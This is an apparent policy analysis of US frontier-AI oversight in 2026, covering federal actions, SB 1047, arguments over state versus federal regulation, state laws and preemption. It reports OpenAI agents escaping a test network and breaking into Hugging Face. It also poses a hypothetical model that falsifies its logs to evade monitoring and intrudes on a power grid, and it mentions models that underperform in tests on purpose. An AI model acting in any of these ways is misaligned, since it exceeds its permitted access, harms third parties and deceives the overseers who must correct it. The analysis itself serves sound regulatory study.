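On September 30 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The commission could ask whether the companies' public claims about safety matched what they did in private. CISA or the federal institute is better placed to judge whether a supposedly isolated network really was isolated. Both helped produce the voluntary practices on escapes from such networks in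 October.

The government lacked access and authority in this case. It could test a finished model that a developer offered, but it had no regular way to see what agents were doing inside the company and no clear right to an immediate answer when they escaped. The voluntary framework for frontier models would not have changed this much, because it is designed around upcoming releases and the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing.

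### The White House Accord

The administration's main political response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. They also promised to keep models from breaking into other systems, a danger that had become more visible that summer. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

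Trump told the companies to do "tremendous self-policing" and promised in September to name someone to oversee the accord, but AP reported in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Until the government sets out a procedure, most of the checking falls to the companies' own teams and the auditors they hire.

An outside auditor could help between crises, for instance by checking whether an isolated test environment has an unguarded connection to the internet, but would be less useful during an escape. Hugging Face needed to know within hours whose agents were in its network and how to shut them out. For the accord to help in such a case, a developer would have to warn the victim and CISA almost immediately, and someone in government would have to be able to check that it had.

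### The administration's case for flexible powers

The administration can argue that it got results without a licensing law. Commerce acted on a reported weakness in Anthropic's Fable within three days of the model's release. Within three weeks the company had blocked the technique used to exploit it, promised the government more access and put the model back on sale. OpenAI accepted a 13-day delay without being ordered to, then put GPT-6 Astra through a voluntary review that its chief executive called productive. In September six companies signed an accord whose terms Congress might have debated for years. General powers can also be applied to new problems as they arise, whereas a detailed statute written in 2024 would probably have contained little about hundreds of agents attacking another company during a test.

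Kessler defended this approach at the July hearing. He did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on releases. He also warned that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. That remark makes it harder to call the path "voluntary", but it supports the administration's claim that a small amount of compulsion can produce a lot of cooperation.

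This case is weaker because so much depended on luck. Amazon found the jailbreak and chose to report it, and Anthropic immediately complied with an order whose legal basis was doubtful. The order restricted access only for foreigners, and American criminals lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If a developer builds a reliable nationality check, the next such order will leave a dangerous model available to everyone in the country who holds a US passport or a green card.

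Using a private letter against a single company also invites suspicion about the government's motive. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. A published standard would also protect the administration, which could use it to show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

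The funding request at the same hearing suggests the department's priorities. BIS asked for its enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million, an increase almost 18 times the $10 million that Congress gives the federal institute. The two sums are not directly comparable, because BIS polices many kinds of exports, but its enforcement officers still need someone to test AI models so that they know which ones to stop.

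Anthropic, the company that lost most from the June order, does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the letter arrived. He wanted it to cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Congress could write this blocking power into law and let Commerce suspend a model immediately for, say, ten days. Any longer suspension would first require a written finding from the institute and a right of appeal to a court.

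## The argument that fragmenting expertise across states weakens oversight

Congress has not given any federal body the power to block an unsafe model, but states can write their own rules for developers that do business there. The fragmentation argument is that states should leave AI oversight to the federal government, because dividing a small number of experts among the states would make it worse. OpenAI made this argument in August 2024 against a California bill, SB 1047. Trade groups and federal officials have since opposed other state bills, often for related reasons.

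### What SB 1047 would have created

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and both chambers passed it in the last week of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered comparable disasters that a model caused while acting with little human supervision.

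Before training such a model, developers would have had to protect it from theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests. Before releasing it, they would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and the bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

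California's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

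The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's Attorney General. Such incidents included a model doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If the bill had been law in July 2026, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack within three days of learning that its agents were probably responsible. It had no general federal duty to report the attack.

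The bill would also have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The state's guidance would have had to be at least consistent with that of NIST and the federal institute, and the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

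Under the bill, developers would have tested the models, and private auditors would have checked whether the developers had complied. The bill did not provide for a state testing laboratory. This matters to the fragmentation argument because testing models requires far more specialists than reading an auditor's report.

### Why the governor vetoed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called its requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Some national-security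 specialists also thought a state could act. Longterm Wiki's copy of a press release from Wiener's office lists as supporters a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre and a former assistant secretary of defence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to a threshold based on a model's cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the threshold could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill ignored where a model was used and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

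Newsom wrote that he disagreed with people who said national security was not California's concern. He added that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but he wanted any such approach to rest on better evidence. The veto is therefore a precedent for criticizing computing thresholds, but not for claiming that states should stay out of the issue.

### How proponents make the argument

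Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the argument in a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024. In it, OpenAI (2024) named OSTP, NIST, the federal institute, the NSC and the defence and intelligence agencies as the bodies with the knowledge and resources to manage AI crises. Kwon wrote that if states compete with them for scarce talent, "it will dilute the already limited expertise across agencies" and make protection against the gravest risks less effective. He accepted that states could make rules on hiring bias and deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants.

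Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That is nearly right. Kwon did object to giving the Attorney General and the new board responsibility for security matters, but he did not say the duties to test, audit and report were bad.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat whom Kwon quoted in support, had made a different case two weeks earlier. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the NIST guidance on which the bill relied did not yet exist. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them, but she did not claim that California would take experts away from Washington.

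In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that states should defer to Congress when "the federal interest is substantial". They also pointed out that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a model that Californians could download. These reasons to prefer a federal law concern evidence and jurisdiction, and they would still apply if AI experts were plentiful. After the veto, Lofgren repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

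Since 2025, proponents have talked more about cost and consistency. In March 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a single federal "front door" for AI companies (Fortune, 2025). Companies that volunteered their models for federal review could have avoided state rules on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). That August, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

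The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate depends on the group's assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that a single set of rules would catch dangerous models more often.

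Kwon's letter is still the clearest statement of the argument about expertise. To support a conclusion about state laws, the argument needs five premises:

1. Judging these risks takes classified information and rare specialists.
2. The federal government has most of both.
3. State regimes draw on the same specialists or impose conflicting duties on developers.
4. Oversight then becomes worse at catching dangers, as well as less convenient.
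5. The federal government will use the capacity it has.

### Secrets and specialists

Testers need classified information to judge nuclear risks and some cyber threats, but they can judge many other risks without it, including much of the risk from biology. The nonprofit METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack. An auditor does not need a clearance to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. Proponents can reply that a tester who sees only the unclassified part of a danger may approve a model that a cleared colleague would want to stop. That is a good reason to have a cleared team examine every frontier model, but not to prevent others from examining them too.

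The federal government has most of the classified information, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for developers. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. The Department of Homeland Security gives clearances to some state officials, so they can already receive certain classified warnings.

Proponents have a better case if they limit the claim to people who understand both weapons and AI models. Most of the nuclear specialists among them probably work for the federal government or its laboratories. This is less likely in cybersecurity, where many of the best people work for private companies.

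Lofgren and Eshoo's point about jurisdiction supports federal control regardless of who employs the experts. Wiener (2024) had already answered part of it in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. His bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it developed its model, so a developer could not escape by moving to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers. But a federal law could reach a group in another state that gave its model away and did no business in California, while Wiener's bill would have had little power over it.

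### Competition for staff and conflicting duties

SB 1047's board had seats for three kinds of specialist that the federal institute also needs. If all 50 states set up such a board, they would need 150 of these specialists. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have excluded many people in industry. States would have to recruit from universities, nonprofits and government, where the institute also recruits.

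But few states would set up such a board, and serving on one need not be a full-time job. A professor could advise California and also help the federal institute. Developers draw many more experts away from the federal government than state boards would, because they pay far more than either level of government, and blocking state laws would not change that.

States can also write rules that take few specialists to enforce. The laws they have enacted for frontier developers mostly require companies to publish information and report incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, supporters of SB 53, Wiener's later bill, tried to satisfy opponents by removing provisions such as independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's thresholds. An official needs some technical knowledge to understand an incident report, but far less than they would need to find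 the reported flaw themselves.

Private auditing could revive the concern about staff. In September 2026 Newsom signed one law that will set criteria for designating independent evaluators and another that creates a register of AI auditors. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), the first law does not itself require developers to hire anyone. If other states make audits compulsory, auditing firms may hire people the federal institute wants to employ. Demand for auditors would grow much less if states accepted each other's audits, because a developer could then use one report in all of them. Steady work might also persuade more people to train as auditors.

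Kwon's letter focused on staff, but later critics have focused on conflicting duties, where obeying one rule means breaking another. At a panel on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group, gave the example of some laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real problem, but it concerns online safety, and dividing weapons experts among the states did not cause it.

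State rules for frontier developers can differ without conflicting. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Utah's 2026 bill, HB 286, would have allowed 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A company could have obeyed both by reporting within 72 hours. The Utah bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

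Even when states' reporting duties are compatible, meeting them takes time. During a breach, the engineers trying to stop it may also have to explain it to three states. A common reporting form would solve much of this problem, and every state could still receive reports.

In a 2026 post, OpenAI argued that a patchwork of laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies. SB 1047 would have spared most small companies because its threshold was $100 million. In the same post, OpenAI praised California, New York and Illinois for building compatible rules, which it called a de facto national standard. They did this without a federal law, which weakens the claim that state regimes inevitably conflict. OpenAI warned that additional provisions could still make the states' rules diverge.

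Counts of state bills are poor evidence of conflict. The trade group found that legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. These counts cover all kinds of AI legislation, so they do not show how many duties a frontier developer faces.

### Whether several teams see less than one

In his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the American political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers, who tended to treat two offices with the same job as waste. He pointed out that engineers deliberately give an aircraft backup parts for vital functions, so that it can keep flying when one part fails. The chance of complete failure falls quickly as the number of parts grows, provided that they fail independently. He saw the American constitution, with its separate branches and overlapping state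 and federal governments, as a similarly redundant system.

Landau's argument does not settle the question for AI. Adding a spare part does not weaken the original, but Kwon was concerned that states would staff their teams with people the federal team needed. A hypothetical example shows how both men could be right.

Suppose one federal team misses 20% of the dangers in the models it tests. If officials divide its staff into two half-size teams, each has fewer specialists and runs fewer tests, so each misses 35%. If their errors are independent, a danger missed by one team is no more likely to be missed by the other. The two teams together then miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of the dangers, which is less than the single team's 20%.

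Now suppose officials divide the staff among three smaller teams, and each misses 60%. All three miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. This is slightly worse than the single team's result, because the third team's extra check does not make up for every team being weaker.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Missed by each team | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if errors coincide |
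|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two half-size teams | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| Three smaller teams | 60% | 22% | 60% |

If the teams always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing, and dividing the staff makes the mistakes more common. For two teams, the break-even point lies between these extremes. Out of 100 dangers, the first team misses 35. If the second team also misses 20 of those 35 (57%), together they miss as many as the single large team. If it misses more than 57%, they do worse.

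Evaluators in different states would probably make some of the same errors. Those without clearances would all have trouble with the same nuclear questions, and a model that deliberately performed badly in tests might fool every team. SB 1047's requirement for consistency with federal guidance would have spared developers some conflicting demands, but evaluators who use the same methods are more likely to overlook the same dangers.

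Extra teams can also raise more false alarms. Suppose that each of the two teams wrongly flags 10% of safe models, again independently, and that either team can stop a release. Together they would stop 19% of safe models. Requiring both teams to agree before stopping a release would reduce the false alarms to 1%, but they would then jointly catch only 42% of the dangers, compared with 80% for the single team.

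State and federal officials are most likely to make different mistakes when the mistakes have political causes. A president who wants to keep a finding quiet can pressure the federal institute, but he cannot dismiss California's Attorney General. If state law requires a developer to publish its safety test results, the public can see them even if the White House objects.

Proponents can answer that the government does not need the states for a second opinion, because the NSA and the federal institute can check each other's work and the UK institute already tests some of the same models. This answer is fair for technical errors but less convincing for political pressure, since both federal bodies answer to the same president and the UK institute has no power over American developers.

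### States as laboratories

In his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), Justice Louis Brandeis gave another reason to let states act separately. The Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that required companies to get a licence to make and sell ice. Brandeis argued that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Unlike Landau, who wanted several parts of a system to guard against the same failure, Brandeis wanted states to try different policies so that others could copy the successful ones.

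Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the December panel. The recent history that OpenAI praised fits this description. California set up a disclosure framework, New York adopted a similar one, and Illinois added independent checks of what companies disclose.

Brandeis's comparison of states to laboratories covers only experiments that do not put the rest of the country at risk. If a state let a developer release a model that could help someone make a virus, people everywhere would be in danger. A stricter reporting rule does not create that danger, although it may raise the price of a product used in other states. Fiefia himself wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

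States may also learn little about catastrophes because these are rare. If no Californian dies in an AI-assisted attack for five years, nobody will know whether the state's law prevented one. Officials can more easily compare how rules work in practice. For example, they could see whether reports that arrive within 72 hours contain enough information to be useful, or whether companies write better ones when they have 15 days.

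### Whether Washington will use its capacity

Kwon had reasons to expect federal action when he wrote his letter in 2024. He cited Biden's executive order, developers' voluntary commitments at the White House, and bills in Congress, including the Future of AI Innovation Act. Trump revoked the order five months later, and Congress has not passed the act.

Wiener was more doubtful about Congress. He wrote in August 2024 that, apart from a ban on TikTok, it had not passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. In *Setting the Record Straight*, his reply to other House Democrats, he added that Congress could override state laws by passing a suitable law of its own. SB 1047's own terms would have made it yield to such a law.

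In 2026, federal officials restricted Anthropic's models within days of their release and reviewed OpenAI's before a wider launch. But Congress gave the institute only about $10 million for the year, and in June the administration told it to stop publishing its model assessments. The federal government therefore uses its existing capacity unpredictably and has left other capacity unfunded.

Proponents can reply that this is a reason to strengthen the federal institute instead of funding 50 weaker ones. They are probably right about testing laboratories, because a new state laboratory would need several years to hire staff and build tests, and would still lack classified information. The reply does not work against a rule requiring companies to report accidents, which a state can enforce without reducing the institute's budget.

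OpenAI now accepts state rules as a temporary measure. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements and promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the recent jump in AI capabilities led the company to endorse four California bills, including some it had not supported before. OpenAI may still think federal rules are better, but its support for these bills suggests it no longer thinks waiting for federal rules is safer than having state ones.

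OpenAI's critics see its lobbying as more self-interested. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that political funds backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm a16z were spending heavily to replace state rules with a national framework. She argued that OpenAI consistently wanted influence over who wrote the rules. That is a reason to examine its claims about expertise carefully, but they may be correct even if OpenAI benefits financially from them.

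### Two separate conclusions

People use the fragmentation argument to support both the conclusion that the federal government should do the technical assessment of national-security risks and the conclusion that states should have no rules of their own for frontier developers. The second conclusion requires much stronger premises.

| Premise | Federal technical assessment | No state rules |
|---|---|---|
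| Judging the risks takes secrets and rare specialists | Must hold for the hardest tests | Must hold for every rule, including incident reporting |
| The federal government has most of both | Must hold for those tests | Must hold for whatever the states would regulate |
| States compete for staff or impose conflicting duties | Must hold for state testing teams | Must hold for all state rules |
| Dividing the work lowers its quality | Must hold for testing | The loss must also exceed what state rules add |
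| The federal government will use its capacity | Must become true as Congress gives it more money and powers | Must be true already, because no other rules would remain |

The case for federal technical assessment is good, at least for nuclear weapons and the most secret cyber threats. A state that hired its own experts to test AI models for nuclear risks would spend a lot on a team that could not see the most important information.

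The case for having no state rules is much weaker. A state court can protect an employee from dismissal for reporting that managers hid a failed test, and it doesn't need weapons expertise to do so. A state could also require a developer to offer its model to the federal institute before release and to publish whether it had done so. That law would increase the institute's access to models without taking any of its staff. An opponent could still object that the law interferes with federal policy, but could not reasonably say that it divides expertise.

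Some state rules fall between testing and disclosure. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, so a court might have had to decide whether the developer had tested its model well enough for biological-weapons risks. Courts already use expert witnesses to judge the work of surgeons and bridge builders, but an expert cannot disclose classified information in open court. A state could avoid this problem by treating a federal test as sufficient evidence of care on classified subjects.

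In its March 2025 proposal, OpenAI moved too quickly from the first conclusion to the second. Under that proposal, a company could have exchanged a binding state duty for a voluntary federal review whose results it could ignore.

Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further. Representative Lori Trahan proposed this for a House bill in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Developers would still face some differences between states, but the public would have some protection even if the federal government did some things badly.

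### The nuclear comparison

In nuclear safety, the federal government controls the main hazard and states have a limited role. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a federal commission licenses reactors and sets their safety rules. When Minnesota tried to impose stricter limits on radioactive releases from a plant at Monticello, a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the state could not. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year.

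Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1959 so that the Atomic Energy Commission could transfer some of its work to states. About 40 "Agreement States" now license and inspect most of the hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive materials within their borders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, now the federal regulator, checks that the states' programmes are adequate and compatible with its own, and it can take the work back. It still regulates reactors itself.

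States also keep powers over matters other than radiation safety. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that the state's purpose was economic. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the court held that federal safety rules did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium.

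Under a similar division for AI, the federal institute would test models for the most serious dangers, while states would protect whistleblowers, receive incident reports and let injured people sue. States might eventually do some of the simpler audits under federal supervision. AI arguably needs central control of the main hazard even more than nuclear power does, because a model, unlike a reactor, can spread to every state in a day.

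The comparison does not support removing state safety rules now. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence, fine an operator and shut down a dangerous reactor, and it keeps inspectors at every operating plant. The federal AI institute can do none of these things. If Congress preempted state rules without creating those powers, it would restrict states as nuclear law does, but without the regulator that makes the restriction reasonable.

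Minnesota's defeat is also a warning about giving one body sole control too early. In 1971 the regulator was still the Atomic Energy Commission, which had a conflict of interest. Minnesota could not enforce its own limits, but the dispute drew attention to the federal limits, and that June the commission proposed much stricter ones.

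## State AI laws and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law covering frontier model developers, and California has passed two more covering the people who check those developers' work. Of the five, only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026. The others start to apply in 2027 and 2028, unless Congress preempts them first.

### What the five laws require

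| Law | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | Who gets incident reports, and when | Audits | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new model, risk summaries, serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
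| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Same framework and model reports as California, serious incidents | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Framework, model reports, risk summaries, serious incidents, audit results | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours | Every year, by an independent third party | Higher for repeat violations | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
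| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to verify AI systems | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | Voluntary | No duty on developers | January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Entry in a state register | No duty on developers | Sets standards for auditors | No duty on developers | Signed September 9, 2026 |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model's release. It requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they measure and reduce catastrophic risk. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level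 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

Because a company writes its own framework and breaks the law if it does not follow it, it has a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Most developers probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

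New York's legislature passed a different law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two states now require identical frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

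Illinois copied much of this and added audits. It was the first state to make developers hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on what the auditors may see and on publishing the results.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), like OpenAI, called them a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues saw an emerging patchwork, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) described New York's law as another unique state standard because of its shorter reporting deadline. A developer can use the same framework and model report, which are costly to prepare, in California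 and New York, but the laws' deadlines and audit requirements differ.

Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will oversee the independent verification organisations that assess AI models. These organisations will need appropriate expertise and credible methods, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. AB 1405 sets standards for the independence and integrity of auditors on the state register, CIO Dive reported. A developer may want a registered auditor when the Illinois requirement begins.

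### What the states themselves have to know

None of the three frontier laws appears to require state officials to test a model. California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, must set up a way to receive incident reports and must review those that developers send. It also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. From January 1, 2027, it must produce an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies.

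Suppose a developer reports that its model hid actions from the company's monitoring software. An emergency manager can record the date and check that the report is complete, but may not know whether the behaviour is a harmless quirk or a warning of something worse. The office could hire one or two specialists or ask the federal institute. SB 53 allows the office and the Attorney General to send incident reports to the federal government, provided they strongly consider any risk to national security, trade secrets or cybersecurity.

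California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." This requires its staff to follow AI research, but not to know how to design a virus.

New York assigned its AI law to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has since 2017 required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the department will receive AI incident reports and can write regulations, and the Attorney General can also enforce parts of the law. Writing good regulations takes more expertise than handling reports. If the office specifies how developers must test for biological risks, for example, it will need the kind of specialist the federal institute also wants.

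In Illinois the reports go to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, as well as to the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The agency already employs radiation specialists because Illinois is an Agreement State for radioactive materials. These specialists could help with a report about a radiological weapon, but not with most reports about hacking. Private auditors will do the detailed checking from 2028.

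SB 53 provides no money or staff for the emergency office's AI work, and none of the three states appears to have published a staff or budget figure for such work by early December. A small office is enough if few reports arrive, but if nobody there can understand them, the state will miss warnings it has on file.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have demanded much more of California. According to the California State Assembly, it would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for auditing AI, plus advanced standards for companies that wanted to exceed them. The signed law gives the work to an existing agency instead. That agency will still need people who can tell a competent verification organisation from a bad one, and state hiring is most likely to compete with federal hiring for these people.

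### One incident and its reports

A hypothetical San Francisco developer with more than $500 million in revenue uses an unreleased model to write software. On the morning of Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been falsifying its activity logs for a week. During that week, the model also broke into the control network of an electricity company in New York. Nobody had asked it to do either, and it was not being tested at the time.

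California counts this as a critical safety incident if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and, in doing so, showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. An uninvited break-in at an electricity company probably meets that test. The company would then face these deadlines, assuming that New York's definition covers the incident and that its clock also starts on discovery:

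| Recipient | When the duty applies | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable police or safety agency, under California law | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tuesday, March 2 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Any critical safety incident | Thursday, March 4 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Any critical safety incident | Tuesday, March 16 |
| Federal government | No general duty on developers | None |

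The electricity company might have to tell CISA, but only if it had noticed the intruder.

Reporting to both states duplicates paperwork but creates no conflict. California asks for the date, a short statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer could send New York a report on Thursday and California a copy the same day. A lawyer might spend several hours checking the differences.

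State and federal law would conflict if federal officials classified details of the break-in because they revealed how a foreign intelligence service attacks power companies. SB 53 would still require the developer to give California a plain account of the incident, but federal law would forbid a complete one. SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish, but has no similar clause for incident reports. However, it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the developer could leave out the classified details.

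Informal requests are more awkward because they do not cancel the state deadlines. If an FBI agent asks the company to tell nobody for three weeks, the company could still report to both states and ask them to keep the matter confidential. California exempts these reports from its public records law.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage does not seem to have come near $1 billion, so the only reportable category that might fit is deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so SB 53's exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception might not apply. But the Attorney General would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just getting through a badly built barrier. Because of the secrecy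 rules, the public would not know whether OpenAI filed a report. California could require reports of such incidents by adding any unauthorised break-in by a frontier model to its list.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first serious attempt to displace state AI laws came in 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. States that enforced their AI laws would have lost federal funding (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the moratorium. Supporters then failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill.

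Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing" (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026). The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to some funding from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The order also directed two White House officials to draft a federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI.

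Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that an executive order cannot block state laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The order could still pressure states through lawsuits and funding. Two months later, the White House pressured Utah without using either, by sending a letter opposing the state's bill.

The Justice Department set up the litigation task force in January 2026, nine months before its separate task force on super intelligence. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, Commerce's list of onerous state laws was stalled in the spring, as was related work at two communications and trade regulators.

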